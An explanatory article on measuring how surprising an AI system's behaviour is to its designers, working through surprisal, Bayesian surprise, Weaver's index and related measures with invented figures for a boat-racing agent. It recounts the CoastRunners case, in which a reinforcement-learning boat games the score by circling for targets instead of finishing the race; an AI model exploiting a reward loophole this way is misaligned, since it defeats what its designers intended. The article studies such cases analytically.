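# Measuring how unexpected an AI system's behaviour is to its designers: surprisal, Bayesian surprise and related measures

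## What it means for a result to be unexpected to its designers

People who build AI systems often report that a system solved its task in a way they did not expect. They usually call the result "surprising" without saying how surprising it was, so readers cannot tell whether the builders had thought it unlikely or had never thought of it. Information theory, the mathematical study of quantities of information, offers several measures of surprise, and cognitive scientists have tested some of them on people. Applied to an AI system, such a measure compares what the system did with what its designers expected it to do.

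In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. The reward was the game's score, which increases when the player hits targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the team had assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

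That 20 per cent measures performance, whereas unexpectedness depends on what particular people thought beforehand. Somebody who had studied the layout of the targets might have considered the lagoon loop quite likely. Measuring how unexpected the loop was to the team therefore requires knowing how probable they had thought it, compared with everything else the boat might have done. OpenAI's post contains one assumption and no probabilities, so nobody can calculate this from it.

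### The terms

The designer is the person or team that specifies an AI system's task, training and test, and whose expectations the measure scores. The task consists of what the system has to do and the rule for judging how well it did. In CoastRunners these two parts did not match, because the team wanted the system to finish the race but the rule counted the targets it hit.

An outcome is one entry in the designer's list of things the system might do or bring about, at a stated level of detail. "The boat finishes the course" is an outcome on a coarse list; a finer list would split it by finishing time. An observer is the designer or anyone else with expectations about the system. A hypothesis is one of the observer's rival accounts of how the system works, and it assigns a probability to each outcome. The observer's predictive model is the set of probabilities they give to all the outcomes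 before seeing which one occurs. An observer with several hypotheses averages the probabilities the hypotheses assign to each outcome, weighting each hypothesis by how strongly they believe it.

Some invented figures for the boat show how these are related. The designer thinks training will most likely produce a racer, but gives some probability to a system that collects points by any route.

| | Weight | Finishes the course | Circles for points | Anything else |
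|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis: racer | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hypothesis: point collector | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Predictive model | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Probability in this table means degree of belief. A designer who gives circling a probability of 0.1 would consider it fair to bet 1 dollar for a profit of 9 dollars if the boat circles. Two people can give circling different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. This reading suits new AI systems because, at a system's first run, there are no earlier runs from which to estimate a frequency.

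Surprise measures usually use the logarithm of a probability. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the designer gave it. With base 2, surprisal is measured in bits and equals the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability, so an outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the designer gave a probability of 0.1 to a boat circling and it circles, the surprisal is about 3.3 bits. The surprisals of independent events add. For example, two independent events with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 occur together with probability 1/8, and their surprisals of 1 and 2 bits sum to 3 bits.

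Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities a predictive model assigns to them. For the table's bottom row, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. If a designer were certain of one outcome, the entropy of their prediction would be zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × log₂(p/q), where p and q are the outcome's probabilities under P and Q. Suppose a colleague believes only in the point collector and so gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence of the colleague's distribution from the designer's is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.8) + 2 × 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 0.55 bits. If the colleague is right, the designer's surprisal will be higher than the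 colleague's by that amount per run, on average. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.48 bits, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state which distribution came first.

### Chance and missing knowledge

A fair die has six equally likely faces, so the entropy of a throw is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Suppose a reader knows only that a certain page of a closed book carries one digit from 1 to 6. She has no reason to favour any digit, so she gives each a probability of 1/6, and the entropy is again 2.58 bits. The two entropies are equal even though the throw is random and the digit is already fixed but unknown to her, a difference that matters to anyone investigating a surprise.

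Once the reader has opened the book, reading the page again will not surprise her, whereas the next throw of the die is as uncertain as the last. She was uncertain because she lacked knowledge that somebody could have given her at any time. The uncertainty about the die comes from chance, at least for anybody who cannot measure the throw in fine physical detail, and studying past throws will not reduce it.

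Both kinds occur in AI systems. Many training methods start from random settings and try random actions, so two runs of the same program can end differently. The lagoon loop looks much more like the unread page. DeepMind (2020), retelling the case, says the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy, the course of action that earns the most reward. On that account, the loop was already the behaviour that earned the most reward before training began. The layout of the targets was available to inspect, and a designer who had used it to calculate the rewards would have given circling a much higher probability.

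A person can read everything written about a system and still not have worked out what follows from it. Much of the older literature on surprising machines is about people in this position, who know the rules because they wrote them.

### Emergence relative to a model

Artificial life researchers, who build lifelike systems in software, robots and other media, often called the behaviour of their creations "emergent" and argued for years about what the word meant. Peter Cariani, drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, gave an influential answer that he called emergence relative to a model. In a 1992 chapter that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère quote in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, he described it as the "deviation of the behavior of a physical system from an observer's model".

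*Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) divides the process into three periods. At first the observer's model predicts the system's behaviour correctly. Then the behaviour departs from the prediction. Finally the observer finds a new model that predicts it correctly again, either by identifying new relations among the quantities already in use or by adding a new quantity to observe. The paper's example is a comet whose path fits neither an ellipse nor a hyperbola. Astronomers might discover another body they had left out of the calculation, or they might have to replace Newton's laws with Einstein's.

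Cariani based his own classification on what the observer must do to predict the system's behaviour again. *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux* (Cariani, 1997) uses the analogy of an alphabet, in which a system can form new strings from existing letters or add new letters. *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) treats novelty as always relative to a model that specifies the possible alternatives. The novelty is combinatorial if the observer can still track the changed behaviour using the model's old categories, and creative if the behaviour becomes predictable again only with new categories.

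A predictive model can assign bits of surprisal only to outcomes that its list can express, so scoring depends on whether the designers' vocabulary covers the outcome. Position, heading and score describe the lagoon loop completely, but nobody had listed it. Failing to list an outcome that the vocabulary covers is probably the more common failure, because the variables can be combined in so many ways. If an outcome needs a variable that the vocabulary lacks, the designers could not have listed it however long they spent.

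Bonabeau and Dessalles disagree with Cariani about when emergence occurs. For them, the failed prediction makes the system harder to describe, and emergence occurs later, when a new model shortens the description again. Measures of surprise can likewise score either the failed forecast, as surprisal does, or the resulting change in the observer's beliefs, as Bayesian surprise does.

On either view, the event is a change in the observer. Bonabeau and Dessalles accept this and point out that an observer's model can change while the system stays the same. David Chalmers likewise calls emergence a psychological property, which depends partly on how hard a given observer finds it to deduce the high-level behaviour from the low-level parts. He thought this account incomplete, because almost every high-level property follows from low-level ones in some non-obvious way, and it seems odd to call an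 ordinary business program's computations emergent just because nobody can read them off the circuits. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, say one challenge in defining emergence is that a phenomenon can look emergent to one observer and reducible to another, depending on their prior knowledge. A measure of a particular group of designers' surprise should reflect this dependence on the observer.

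### The design, observation and surprise test

In 1999, Ronald and colleagues proposed a practical test for emergence, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, because they thought their field used the word too freely. The test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and has three conditions. First, the designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a design language. Second, the observer knows the design fully but describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a different language, the observation language. Third, the causal link between the local interactions and the system's behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

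People are easily surprised, so the test depends mainly on how long the surprise lasts. A system fails if a little thought is enough to connect its rules with its behaviour.

The authors tried the test on four systems. In one, a simulated wasps' nest, each wasp moves about a three-dimensional grid and places bricks according to a lookup table that matches the bricks it detects nearby to an action. The observer describes the resulting structures in terms of architecture and marvels at how closely they resemble real nests. The authors judged the nest-building emergent.

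Langton's ant, a still simpler example, moves over a grid of black and white cells. It paints each black cell white and turns left, and paints each white cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The rules don't mention a highway, and this example also passed the test.

The third system was a flock of simulated birds, each of which follows three steering rules: avoid crowding, match the average heading of nearby birds, and move towards their average position. The flock parts round an obstacle and rejoins on the far side. The authors say it was a clear case of emergence when it was first reported in 1987, but add that it arguably no longer passes the test, because widespread use of the technique in computer graphics has removed the surprise. The birds' rules are unchanged,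 so the surprise faded because observers had become more experienced.

The wall-following robot failed Ronald and colleagues' test of emergence. It had two built-in behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it travel alongside walls. The roboticist Luc Steels had called this emergent because no part of the controller sensed or used the category "equal distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues accepted that the robot's design and its observed behaviour were described in different languages, but they did not consider the behaviour surprising, because an observer who knows about the two built-in behaviours can readily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

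All four verdicts are the authors' own reports of whether they were surprised. They did not ask other observers or set a threshold for how hard the link must be to see. The flocking case also shows that the third clause combines two conditions: the behaviour is unexpected, and the link is hard to see. An animator who has watched hundreds of simulated flocks gives flocking a probability close to 1, but may still be unable to explain how three steering rules produce it.

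In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) call neural-network classifiers, such as programs that read handwriting, emergent because an observer who knows every connection and weight still cannot fully explain how the network handles new inputs, or predict it without exact computation. Practically every present-day AI system meets that standard, so the standard does not distinguish one result from another. Ronald and Sipper use "unsurprising surprise" for the reaction of an engineer who expects the network to work but is amazed whenever she thinks hard about why it does. They reserve "surprising surprise" for cases that leave the observer utterly taken aback.

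A result can be hard to explain without being improbable. In an invented story in Ronald and Sipper's *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, an engineer builds a face scanner that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in tests but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different. She cannot explain either figure in terms of neurons and weights, but only the second was improbable under her predictive model and would therefore have a high surprisal. The CoastRunners boat shows the reverse, because its designers did not expect the loop but could explain it in a sentence about reappearing targets.

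So a score computed from a predictive model measures failed expectation, not difficulty of explanation. Ronald and colleagues remark that anyone who accepts Cariani's definition would want to document their expectations before declaring that something has emerged, and they suggest that the test might then read "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". They kept no such record for the nest, the ant, the flock or the robot, so readers have only their word that three of the four once surprised people. If they had recorded a probability for the highway before the ant's first run, its surprisal would be the negative logarithm of that probability.

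## The measures of surprise and how they differ

A designer who has recorded a predictive model still has to choose a formula for surprise, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same pair of results in opposite order. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) examines ten measures that neuroscientists use to study how brains react to unexpected events. Eight of the ten have two versions, in most cases because the observer may or may not allow for an abrupt change in the environment, giving 18 definitions in total.

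One taxonomy sorts measures of surprise into four classes according to what they quantify. Prediction surprise measures how unlikely an observation was, or how far it fell from the observer's best guess. Information-gain surprise measures how much the observation changed the observer's beliefs. Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed, and confidence-corrected surprise explicitly accounts for how firmly the observer held their beliefs. Surprisal needs a single probability as input, whereas Bayesian surprise needs the observer's weight on every hypothesis.

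Some useful measures are missing from the 18. Excess surprisal and Warren Weaver's surprise index need only a predictive model, so they fit most naturally in the prediction surprise class. Optimisation power also requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and belongs to none of the four classes.

### A boat race with two hypotheses

Suppose a designer trains an agent to race a boat and lists four possible outcomes. The designer assigns a 95 per cent probability to the reward tracking the goal of finishing (H1) and 5 per cent to the reward having a loophole (H2). All the figures are invented.

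| | Weight | A: finishes | B: crashes | C: scores points without finishing | D: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: reward tracks the goal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| H2: reward has a loophole | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Predictive model | | 0.77 | 0.185 | 0.03975 | 0.00525 |

In the bottom row, C has probability 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.03975, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from H2, the hypothesis the designer thought unlikely. D is a catch-all for every outcome the designer did not list. Most of its small probability comes from H1, because H1 has much more weight.

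### Surprisal

The surprisal of an outcome x is

surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of x in the predictive model. Modirshanechi and colleagues call it Shannon surprise and trace it to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and to Myron Tribus's 1961 work in statistical physics. The word is apparently older than Tribus: the encyclopaedia article *Information content* credits it to a 1951 report by Edward Samson. Chemists give it another sense. In IUPAC's *surprisal* entry, it is a function relating a prior distribution of the products of a reaction to the distribution that chemists observe or calculate.

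For the boat, C has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.03975, or about 4.65 bits, and D has −log₂ 0.00525, or about 7.57 bits. Finishing has 0.38 bits and crashing 2.43 bits. So on this measure D is the most surprising thing the boat could do, by almost 3 bits.

This measure is probably the closest to the everyday meaning of "surprise". Modirshanechi and colleagues make a similar point about prediction surprise in general. They start from a dictionary definition of surprise as the feeling caused by something unexpected, and arrive at prediction surprise by leaving out the feeling and reading "unexpected" as "unlikely under the current belief".

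A designer needs only P(C) to compute the surprisal of C, and doesn't have to explain why they chose that probability. Two designers with quite different theories of the boat will therefore get the same surprisal if their theories average to the same P(C). If a designer gives an outcome zero probability and it happens, its surprisal is infinite and cannot be averaged with other scores.

For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a finishing time, the predictive model gives a probability density. Strimmer Lab's *Entropy and KL information* points out that the logarithmic score can then be negative, because a density can be greater than 1. The score also changes if the designer switches from minutes to seconds. To get a figure comparable with those for A to D, the designer has to divide the times into intervals.

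Several other measures in the taxonomy are closely related to surprisal. The state prediction error, which Gläscher and colleagues introduced in 2010, is 1 − P(x), or about 0.96 for C and 0.99 for D. It always ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal. The taxonomy calls two such measures indistinguishable, meaning that one is a strictly increasing function of the other and an experimenter could learn nothing from one that the other would not also reveal. They are not quite interchangeable for reporting, because the state prediction error is close to 1 for all rare outcomes. Its values for an outcome with one chance in 100 and an outcome with one chance in a million differ by less than 0.01.

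Absolute and squared error compare the observation with a single best guess. If the designer predicts a score of 10,000 and the boat gets 12,000, the absolute error is 2,000. Unsigned reward prediction error is a special case based only on reward, including the reward still to come. It is a poor measure of a designer's surprise because a boat that earned exactly the predicted score by circling in a lagoon would have an error of zero.

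The last member of this class, minimised free energy, is for observers who cannot compute their updated beliefs exactly and instead use the best approximation from a simpler family. It equals the surprisal plus the KL divergence between the approximate updated belief and the exact one, so it is never lower than the surprisal and grows as the approximation gets worse.

### Allowing for how uncertain the prediction was

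Suppose another designer builds a system with 1,000 possible outcomes and has no idea which will occur, so they give each a probability of 1/1,000. Whatever happens will have a surprisal of about 10 bits, more than D in the boat race. But this designer expected an improbable outcome, since all 1,000 were improbable and one of them had to happen.

Excess surprisal deals with this by subtracting the entropy of the predictive model, which is the surprisal the designer expected on average:

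excess surprisal(x) = −log₂ P(x) − H, where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

and the sum runs over all the outcomes y. In the 1,000-outcome case, every outcome has an excess of zero. The entropy of the boat designer's predictive model is about 0.97 bits, so C has an excess of 3.69 bits and D an excess of 6.61. Finishing has an excess of −0.59 bits, since the designer would be less surprised by it than they expected to be.

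Weaver had the same concern in 1948. His surprise index, as Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, sets it out, is

surprise index(x) = Σ P(y)² / P(x)

The numerator is the probability the designer expects, on average, to have given to the outcome that occurs. Each outcome y occurs with probability P(y), so the numerator is the sum of P(y)² over all outcomes. If N outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 for all of them, however large N is. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. Nearly everybody has two, so two legs has an index of about 1 and any other number has a very large index.

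For the boat, the sum of the squares is 0.6287. The index is therefore 0.6287/0.03975, or 15.8, for C, 119.8 for D, and 0.82 for finishing.

Weaver spent hours trying to calculate the sum for two standard distributions, the Poisson and the binomial, and gave up, calling the series a "dreadfully sticky mess". In 1951 R. M. Redheffer solved the Poisson case, with a colleague's help in recognising the answer as a Bessel function. For a Poisson distribution with a large mean λ, the sum is close to 1/(2√(πλ)), so it shrinks as the distribution spreads out. With a finite list like the boat designer's, anyone can do the sum on a calculator.

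Weaver's index and excess surprisal are almost the same. The base-2 logarithm of the index is the surprisal of x minus the collision entropy, −log₂ Σ P(y)², which is another measure of average uncertainty. For the boat designer, the collision entropy is 0.67 bits, while the ordinary entropy, which excess surprisal subtracts, is 0.97 bits. Both corrections subtract one constant from the surprisal of every outcome, so neither changes the order of outcomes within a single predictive model, and D stays ahead of C. They are useful for comparing surprises across systems or designers, where uncertainty varies between forecasts.

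### Bayesian surprise

All the measures so far treat the predictive model as a single list of probabilities. Bayesian surprise depends instead on the hypotheses behind it. Pierre Baldi proposed the idea in 2002 and developed it with the neuroscientist Laurent Itti. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), argue that an observation carries no surprise if it leaves the observer's beliefs where they were. They therefore measure the distance between the observer's beliefs after the observation and before it:

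Bayesian surprise(x) = Σ w(h|x) log₂ [ w(h|x) / w(h) ]

Here w(h) is the observer's weight on hypothesis h before seeing x, w(h|x) is the weight afterwards, and the sum runs over the hypotheses. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe the quantity as the amount of information needed to turn the old beliefs into the new ones. Itti and Baldi proposed the "wow" as its unit, which is equal to one bit and corresponds to a twofold change in the weight on a hypothesis.

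To compute it, the designer needs a list of hypotheses, a weight for each, and the probability each gives to the outcome that occurred. Bayes' theorem supplies the new weights. If the boat scores points without finishing, the new weight on the loophole is 0.05 × 0.70/0.03975, or 0.8805, and the weight on H1 falls to 0.1195. The designer has gone from 95 per cent confidence in the reward to 12 per cent. Then

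Bayesian surprise(C) = 0.8805 × log₂(0.8805/0.05) + 0.1195 × log₂(0.1195/0.95) = 3.644 − 0.357

or about 3.29 bits.

If D happens instead, the weight on the loophole rises only from 0.05 to 0.0952. The same calculation gives 0.0885 − 0.0637, or about 0.025 bits. D was between seven and eight times less likely than C, yet its Bayesian surprise is less than a hundredth of C's. Even the ordinary finish has slightly more, at 0.029 bits, because finishing is four times as probable under H1 as under H2, while D is only twice as probable under H2 as under H1.

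Itti and Baldi discuss a case just like D, in which an observation is very improbable under both of two rival hypotheses. They call it a strong outlier that carries very little surprise, because it does not help the observer decide between the two. In their terms, an alarm that responded only to improbability would produce a false positive.

High surprisal means that the designer thought the behaviour was very unlikely, while high Bayesian surprise means that seeing it changed the designer's mind about how the system works. Both are high for a designer who sees C, who therefore has good reason to examine the reward. For a designer who sees D, only surprisal is high, as it would be for someone who draws a royal flush in an honest card game.

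It is less clear whether D deserves its low score. Bayesian surprise only measures how weight shifts among hypotheses the designer already had. If the boat did something that no version of H1 or H2 could account for, the designer would presumably want a third hypothesis, but the formula doesn't measure that need. Baldi (2002) concedes a related limitation in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*. When data stop producing surprise, they are no longer informative about the hypotheses under consideration, but this does not mean that any of those hypotheses is good.

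The strongest argument for Bayesian surprise over surprisal is Baldi's "white snow" paradox. An untuned analogue television shows random dots. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprisal is very high, yet the snow is boring to watch. On Baldi's account, the first moment of snow changes what the viewer believes about the signal and is surprising on both measures. A few seconds later the viewer expects snow and each new frame barely changes their beliefs, so the Bayesian surprise is practically zero while the surprisal stays high.

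AI systems produce plenty of snow, or behaviour that is improbable but uninformative. If an untrained boat picks one of four moves at random 1,000 times, the resulting sequence has a surprisal of 2,000 bits. The boat will almost certainly never repeat it, and an observer would learn nothing from that particular sequence. Excess surprisal would also handle this case, since every sequence is equally likely. It would not help with D, where the designer made a confident forecast and something else happened.

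Bayesian surprise falls as the observer learns. Suppose the boat circles for points a second time. The designer now gives C a probability of 0.62, so its surprisal is 0.70 bits and its Bayesian surprise is 0.18 bits. Baldi shows that for simple learners, such as one estimating a coin's bias, the surprise of each new observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. Researchers who report how surprising a behaviour was should therefore say whether the figure is for its first appearance.

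A simpler measure might be how much an observation reduces the designer's uncertainty about the hypotheses. Baldi considers this but rejects it because the difference between the entropies before and after the observation can be negative. C illustrates this. The designer learns a great deal, but their uncertainty about H1 and H2 rises from 0.29 bits before the race to 0.53 bits after it, because they go from near-certainty of one hypothesis to a less firm belief in the other.

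Itti and Baldi call their measure the only consistent definition of surprise under minimal assumptions. Their argument gives a good reason to compare beliefs before and after an observation, but they choose KL divergence over other possible distances for its mathematical advantages. The argument also doesn't show that it is wrong to call an event surprising because it is improbable. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020), in *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, more cautiously observe that the formal accounts of surprise share features, correlate imperfectly and sometimes diverge.

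### The link between Bayesian surprise and surprisal

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove a result that explains why surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ. If the observer assumes that no abrupt change can occur, Bayesian surprise equals the outcome's average surprisal across the hypotheses minus its surprisal under the predictive model, which is the mixture of those hypotheses.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of a hypothesis's old weight to its new weight is P(x)/P(x|h), where P(x|h) is the probability of the outcome x under h. The logarithm of that ratio is the surprisal under h minus the surprisal under the predictive model. Averaging this difference over the hypotheses with their old weights proves the result. The average of log₂ [w(h)/w(h|x)] with the old weights is the KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, the reverse of the direction in Itti and Baldi's formula.

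In the boat race, C has a surprisal of 7.644 bits under H1 and 0.515 bits under H2. The weighted average is 0.95 × 7.644 + 0.05 × 0.515, or 7.287 bits. Subtracting C's surprisal under the predictive model, 4.653 bits, leaves 2.634 bits. D has a surprisal of 7.644 bits under H1 and 6.644 bits under H2, which gives a weighted average of 7.594 bits. Subtracting its 7.573 bits under the predictive model leaves about 0.02 bits.

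Bayesian surprise measures how much the hypotheses differed in the probability they gave to what happened. If they all gave an outcome the same probability, whether one half or one in a billion, the average surprisal equals the surprisal of the average probability, and the difference between them, the Bayesian surprise, is zero. Nobody can therefore calculate Bayesian surprise from a designer's published forecast. Someone who knows only that P(C) was 0.03975 cannot tell whether a loophole hypothesis contributed most of it or every hypothesis gave C a probability of about 4 per cent.

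### The direction of the divergence

This result gives 2.63 bits for C instead of 3.29. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they put the two distributions in opposite orders, and authors have used the name "Bayesian surprise" for both.

Baldi's 2002 paper takes the prior relative to the posterior and averages over the prior, as do Modirshanechi and colleagues. In 2005, Baldi and Itti took the posterior relative to the prior and averaged over the posterior, and later papers such as *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction* have adopted that version. Baldi says that the asymmetry does not matter in most cases and that anyone bothered by it could use a symmetrised version.

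The choice of weights determines which hypothesis contributes most to the result for C. C cuts the weight on H1 by a factor of about 8 and multiplies the weight on H2 by about 17.6. The old weights give 0.95 × 2.991 − 0.05 × 4.138 = 2.634 bits, and nearly everything comes from the fall in H1, which the designer used to believe. With the new weights, nearly everything comes from the rise in H2, which the designer now believes.

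The posterior-relative-to-prior version equals the surprisal under the predictive model minus the average surprisal under the hypotheses, this time weighted by their posterior probabilities. For C, the average is 0.1195 × 7.644 + 0.8805 × 0.515 = 1.367 bits, and 4.653 − 1.367 gives 3.286. C's 4.65 bits of surprisal can therefore be read as 3.29 bits of revision to the designer's explanation and about 1.37 bits of bad luck or chance that remain even after the revision. For D, the two parts are 0.02 and 7.55 bits.

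Neither part can be negative when the outcomes are discrete, so this version can never exceed the surprisal. It also can't exceed the value it reaches when an outcome makes the least likely hypothesis certain. If that hypothesis started with a weight of 0.05, this maximum is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

Bayesian surprise has no upper limit when it is computed as the divergence of the prior relative to the posterior. If H1 had given C a probability of zero, observing C would have eliminated H1, and the Bayesian surprise would be infinite under Baldi's formula but 4.32 bits under the later one. This matters in practice because designers do write down accounts that rule out some behaviours.

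The two versions also differ when averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their predictive probabilities. The average of the posterior-relative-to-prior version is the mutual information between outcomes and hypotheses, a standard measure of how much one can expect to learn from an experiment. For the boat, it is 0.16 bits. The designer's total uncertainty about H1 and H2 is 0.29 bits, so they could expect one race to remove just over half of it. The average of Baldi's version is a related quantity with the distributions swapped. It is 0.14 bits for the boat, but it can't be interpreted as an expected reduction in uncertainty.

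Both versions rank the four outcomes in the same order, with C far above D. The posterior-relative-to-prior version seems the better default for scoring a designer's surprise, because it stays finite and divides the surprisal neatly into parts.

### Postdictive surprise

Designers may care less about which hypothesis is true than about what the system will do next. Postdictive surprise, which Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares predictive models where Bayesian surprise compares weights on hypotheses:

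postdictive surprise(x) = Σ P(y) log₂ [ P(y) / P(y|x) ]

P(y) is the probability the observer gave to outcome y before seeing x, and P(y|x) is the probability they give it for the next occasion after seeing x. After C, the designer's probabilities for the next race are 0.272 for finishing, 0.102 for crashing, 0.617 for scoring without finishing and 0.009 for anything else. The postdictive surprise is about 1.15 bits. After D, the forecast hardly changes, and the postdictive surprise is about 0.01 bits.

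This measure cannot exceed the Bayesian surprise taken in the same direction, which is 2.63 bits for C. Different hypotheses can make similar predictions, so a large change in belief may barely change the forecast. In the extreme case, two hypotheses make the same predictions for everything on the designer's list and differ only in mechanism. No result on the list can distinguish them, though the designer could do so by adding new tests.

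### Abrupt changes and confidence

Bayesian surprise, as described so far, assumes that one hypothesis stays true throughout. But operators update AI systems and change the environments they run in, sometimes without telling the people who made the forecasts. Forecasters who haven't been told want to know whether a strange result is a rare event in the old system or an ordinary one in a new system.

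The Bayes factor surprise, from Liakoni and colleagues (2021), addresses this with a ratio:

Bayes factor surprise(x) = P₀(x) / P(x)

P(x) is the probability of x under the observer's current beliefs. P₀(x) is the probability they would give x if they reset their beliefs to those appropriate after a change, before observing the new conditions. Suppose the designer holds the 0.95 and 0.05 beliefs after watching many races, and would return to even odds between H1 and H2 after any change to the reward or the track. Then P₀(C) is 0.3525, and the ratio for C is 0.3525/0.03975, or 8.87. The ratio for D is 1.43, and the ratio for finishing is 0.65, which is mild evidence that nothing has changed.

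An observer who also has a probability for the change itself can use the ratio to calculate the probability that one has occurred. If the designer thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a change just before the race, C raises it to 8.2 per cent and D to 1.4 per cent. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that an ideal observer's new beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs reached by updating the current ones as usual and those reached by starting again with the reset beliefs. The weight on the second set is the probability that a change has occurred.

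A higher P₀(x) lowers surprisal and raises the Bayes factor surprise. If C would be quite likely after a change, allowing for a 1 per cent chance of change makes C a little more probable overall, and its surprisal falls from 4.65 to 4.54 bits. C's higher probability after a change also makes its Bayes factor surprise larger, because C is then better evidence of a change. If the reset beliefs give every outcome the same probability, the two measures rank outcomes identically. The taxonomy also includes a second version of surprisal, which ignores the possibility of a change. Modirshanechi and colleagues added it because experiments indicate that people do not actively consider a change while predicting, even though they allow for one when they update their beliefs afterwards.

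The measure suits systems with a track record. It is useless for the first run of a new system, because the current beliefs are still the starting beliefs, so the ratio is 1 whatever happens.

Confidence-corrected surprise starts from the intuition that a wrong prediction should surprise people more if they were sure of it. Faraji and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, compare the observer's beliefs before the event with the beliefs that somebody with no prior preference among the hypotheses would hold after it:

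confidence-corrected surprise(x) = Σ w(h) log₂ [ w(h) / u(h|x) ]

where u(h|x) is the weight such an open-minded person would give to h having seen x. After C, this person would put 0.993 on the loophole. The designer had put 0.95 on the opposite hypothesis, and the divergence is about 6.50 bits. After D, the open-minded person would favour the loophole by two to one, and the result is about 1.25 bits.

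Without abrupt changes, this quantity is the sum of the surprisal, the Bayesian surprise in Baldi's direction and the observer's commitment to their beliefs (the negative entropy of those beliefs), minus a term that depends only on the outcome. It still ranks C above D, but D is no longer negligible. Roughly, the measure is high when the observer was sure and the evidence on its own points the other way. Outsiders may have this in mind when they say that a development team should have been more surprised than it was.

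The values for all four outcomes are as follows, in bits except for the two ratios.

| Measure | A: finishes | B: crashes | C: scores only | D: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.38 | 2.43 | 4.65 | 7.57 |
| Excess surprisal | −0.59 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 6.61 |
| Weaver's surprise index (ratio) | 0.82 | 3.40 | 15.8 | 119.8 |
| Bayesian surprise, posterior relative to prior | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.29 | 0.02 |
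| Bayesian surprise, prior relative to posterior | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.63 | 0.02 |
| Postdictive surprise | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Bayes factor surprise, even odds after a change (ratio) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.43 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 0.14 | 0.33 | 6.50 | 1.25 |

### Optimisation power

People who say that an AI system surprised them often mean that it did remarkably well. None of the measures in the table depends on whether an outcome was good. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that does, for any process that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly:

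optimisation power(x) = −log₂ R(outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

R is a reference distribution that describes what would happen with no optimisation. The simplest version counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimisation power is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. A result that only one random attempt in a million would match has 19.9 bits.

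Yudkowsky describes optimisation power as how surprised an observer would be by an event if they believed there were no optimisers around. It is a surprisal, but it uses the probability of getting that outcome or any better one, as judged by an imaginary observer who thinks no optimiser is at work. The designers of an AI system, however, built an optimiser and expect it to work. Suppose a boat steered at random finishes one race in 1,000, and no outcome ranks above finishing. A trained boat that finishes then shows about 10 bits of optimisation power, but its designer, who gave finishing a probability of 0.77, has a surprisal of only 0.38 bits.

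Optimisation power depends on the ranking of outcomes as much as on the reference distribution. In this comparison R is always the designer's own predictive model, so only the ranking varies. If outcomes are ranked by the game's score, scoring points without finishing comes first, and its optimisation power is 4.65 bits, the same as its surprisal. If they are ranked by the designer's wishes, finishing comes first and scoring points without finishing comes second. The probability of an outcome at least that good is then 0.77 + 0.03975, so the optimisation power is only 0.30 bits. Under either ranking, the outcome ranked last has zero optimisation power, however improbable it is.

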